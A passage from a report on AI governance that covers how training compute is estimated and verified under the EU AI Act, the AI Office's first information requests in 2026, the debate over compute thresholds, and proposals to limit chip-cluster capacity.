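Calculating operations from parameters and training tokens gives the most precise estimate. If the result is within the Commission's 30% margin, a reported figure above 1.43e26 FLOP means the model crossed 1e26. But this method relies on the developer's own figures, so the less precise records of power, chip counts and spending are still needed to check them.

### The EU's first requests

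The European Commission can demand documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models, and can fine those that ignore a formal request or give misleading answers. It needs no new law to ask for chip-hours, utilization, parameter counts and both calculations.

The European Commission's AI Office began to use its investigatory powers in August 2026, within weeks of receiving them. Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first requests to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but that seems too late, because Euractiv reported the requests on August 26 in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

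Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. One set asked how developers protect their models, monitor them after release and let outside experts test them. The other asked about copyright and summaries of training data. None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute.

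Compute still affected which questions developers had to answer. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, and a model enters that category mainly by crossing 1e25 FLOP. A developer could have avoided those questions by understating its compute. The Commission's AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be more likely than satellite images to reveal an unreported training run.

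In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request doesn't imply that a company has broken the law.

### How much accuracy a threshold needs

Heim and Koessler (2024), in an expanded version of Heim's *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute should serve only as an "initial filter". More training compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to make it more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. None of these connections is exact, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it to choose which models to examine, then base each developer's obligations on tests of its model's capabilities. EU law already works this way for online platforms, which have to assess their risks once they reach 45 million monthly users.

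If the threshold only selects models for testing, an error of a factor of two matters less. A model wrongly counted as above the threshold goes through some tests, and its developer may then be free of further duties. Missing a model that is above the threshold is worse, because nobody tests it.

Heim and Koessler also argue that stricter requirements should go with higher thresholds. MIRI's proposal does the opposite by setting the strictest requirement, a ban, at 1e24 FLOP. MIRI wants to stop dangerous models from being trained, whereas a filter only has to find models worth testing. But with such a low limit, enforcing the ban depends on finding sites that outsiders can hardly see.

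The computer scientist Sara Hooker doubts that thresholds work even as a filter. Erben and colleagues summarize and answer her objections:

- Smaller models often outperform larger ones, so compute is an increasingly unreliable guide to capability. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.
- Neither 1e25 nor 1e26 has a clear scientific justification. They agree that lawmakers should explain their reasoning, and would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of a fixed level of danger.
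- The laws don't specify how to count operations in short number formats or newer types of model. They reply that a hardware estimate works the same way for any model.

Their last answer is only partly convincing. Chip-hours don't depend on the type of model, but converting them to FLOP still depends on the number format. The Commission's guidelines have since settled how to count short formats, but not how to count the answers that a model generates in reinforcement learning. Better measurements can't settle that, because the disagreement is about what to measure. Heim and Koessler would avoid the problem by counting only pre-training. An outsider would then have to know when pre-training ended, which is hard to tell if the same chips go straight on to reinforcement learning.

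Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's threshold from 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP, mainly because the current one covers too many models for a regulator to examine well. The higher threshold would also be easier to check with outside estimates. A site that can reach 1e26 FLOP in 90 days is ten times as large as one that can reach 1e25 in that time, and satellites can usually find sites of that size. Erben and colleagues still consider comprehensive verification unlikely without new laws or international agreements.

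### Limiting capacity instead of runs

Koopmanschap and Barten instead argue that wherever there are enough chips to break an agreement, those chips should be under some form of control, whatever the owner says they are for.

A capacity limit is easier to check from outside because only the errors in power and chip type matter, and together they give a factor of 1.8. The 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 1e20 FLOP/s for reporting a cluster. If the law specifies the FP8 peak, an observer could be over 99% sure that the invented site, with an estimated 2.4e20 FLOP/s, is above that limit. The same observer would be only 65% sure that the site's run crossed 1e26 FLOP.

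Limiting chip capacity would restrict not only training but also inference, which training thresholds don't count. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model trained with less compute than the threshold might match a larger one if it uses more computing to answer each question. A model at the level of GPT-4 may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference, but someone who counts only training operations would miss any gain there is.

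But many more owners would come under control, including those who never train a large model. A company that uses AI only to answer customers' questions would have to admit inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether control is technically feasible, not the legal, commercial and political obstacles.

They divide the task into keeping inspected sites from breaking the rules, tracking new chips, and finding chips that owners have hidden. For inspected sites, the last resort is to switch off the power. New chips are fairly easy to track because TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. A low limit makes both tasks more expensive but not impossible.

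Hidden chips become impossible to find when a cluster is small enough. MIRI's limit is 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s draw about 23 kW of IT power, hundreds of times less than the 10 MW that satellites can reliably detect. If inspectors track all new chips, they only have to search among the millions that owners already had when the agreement began.
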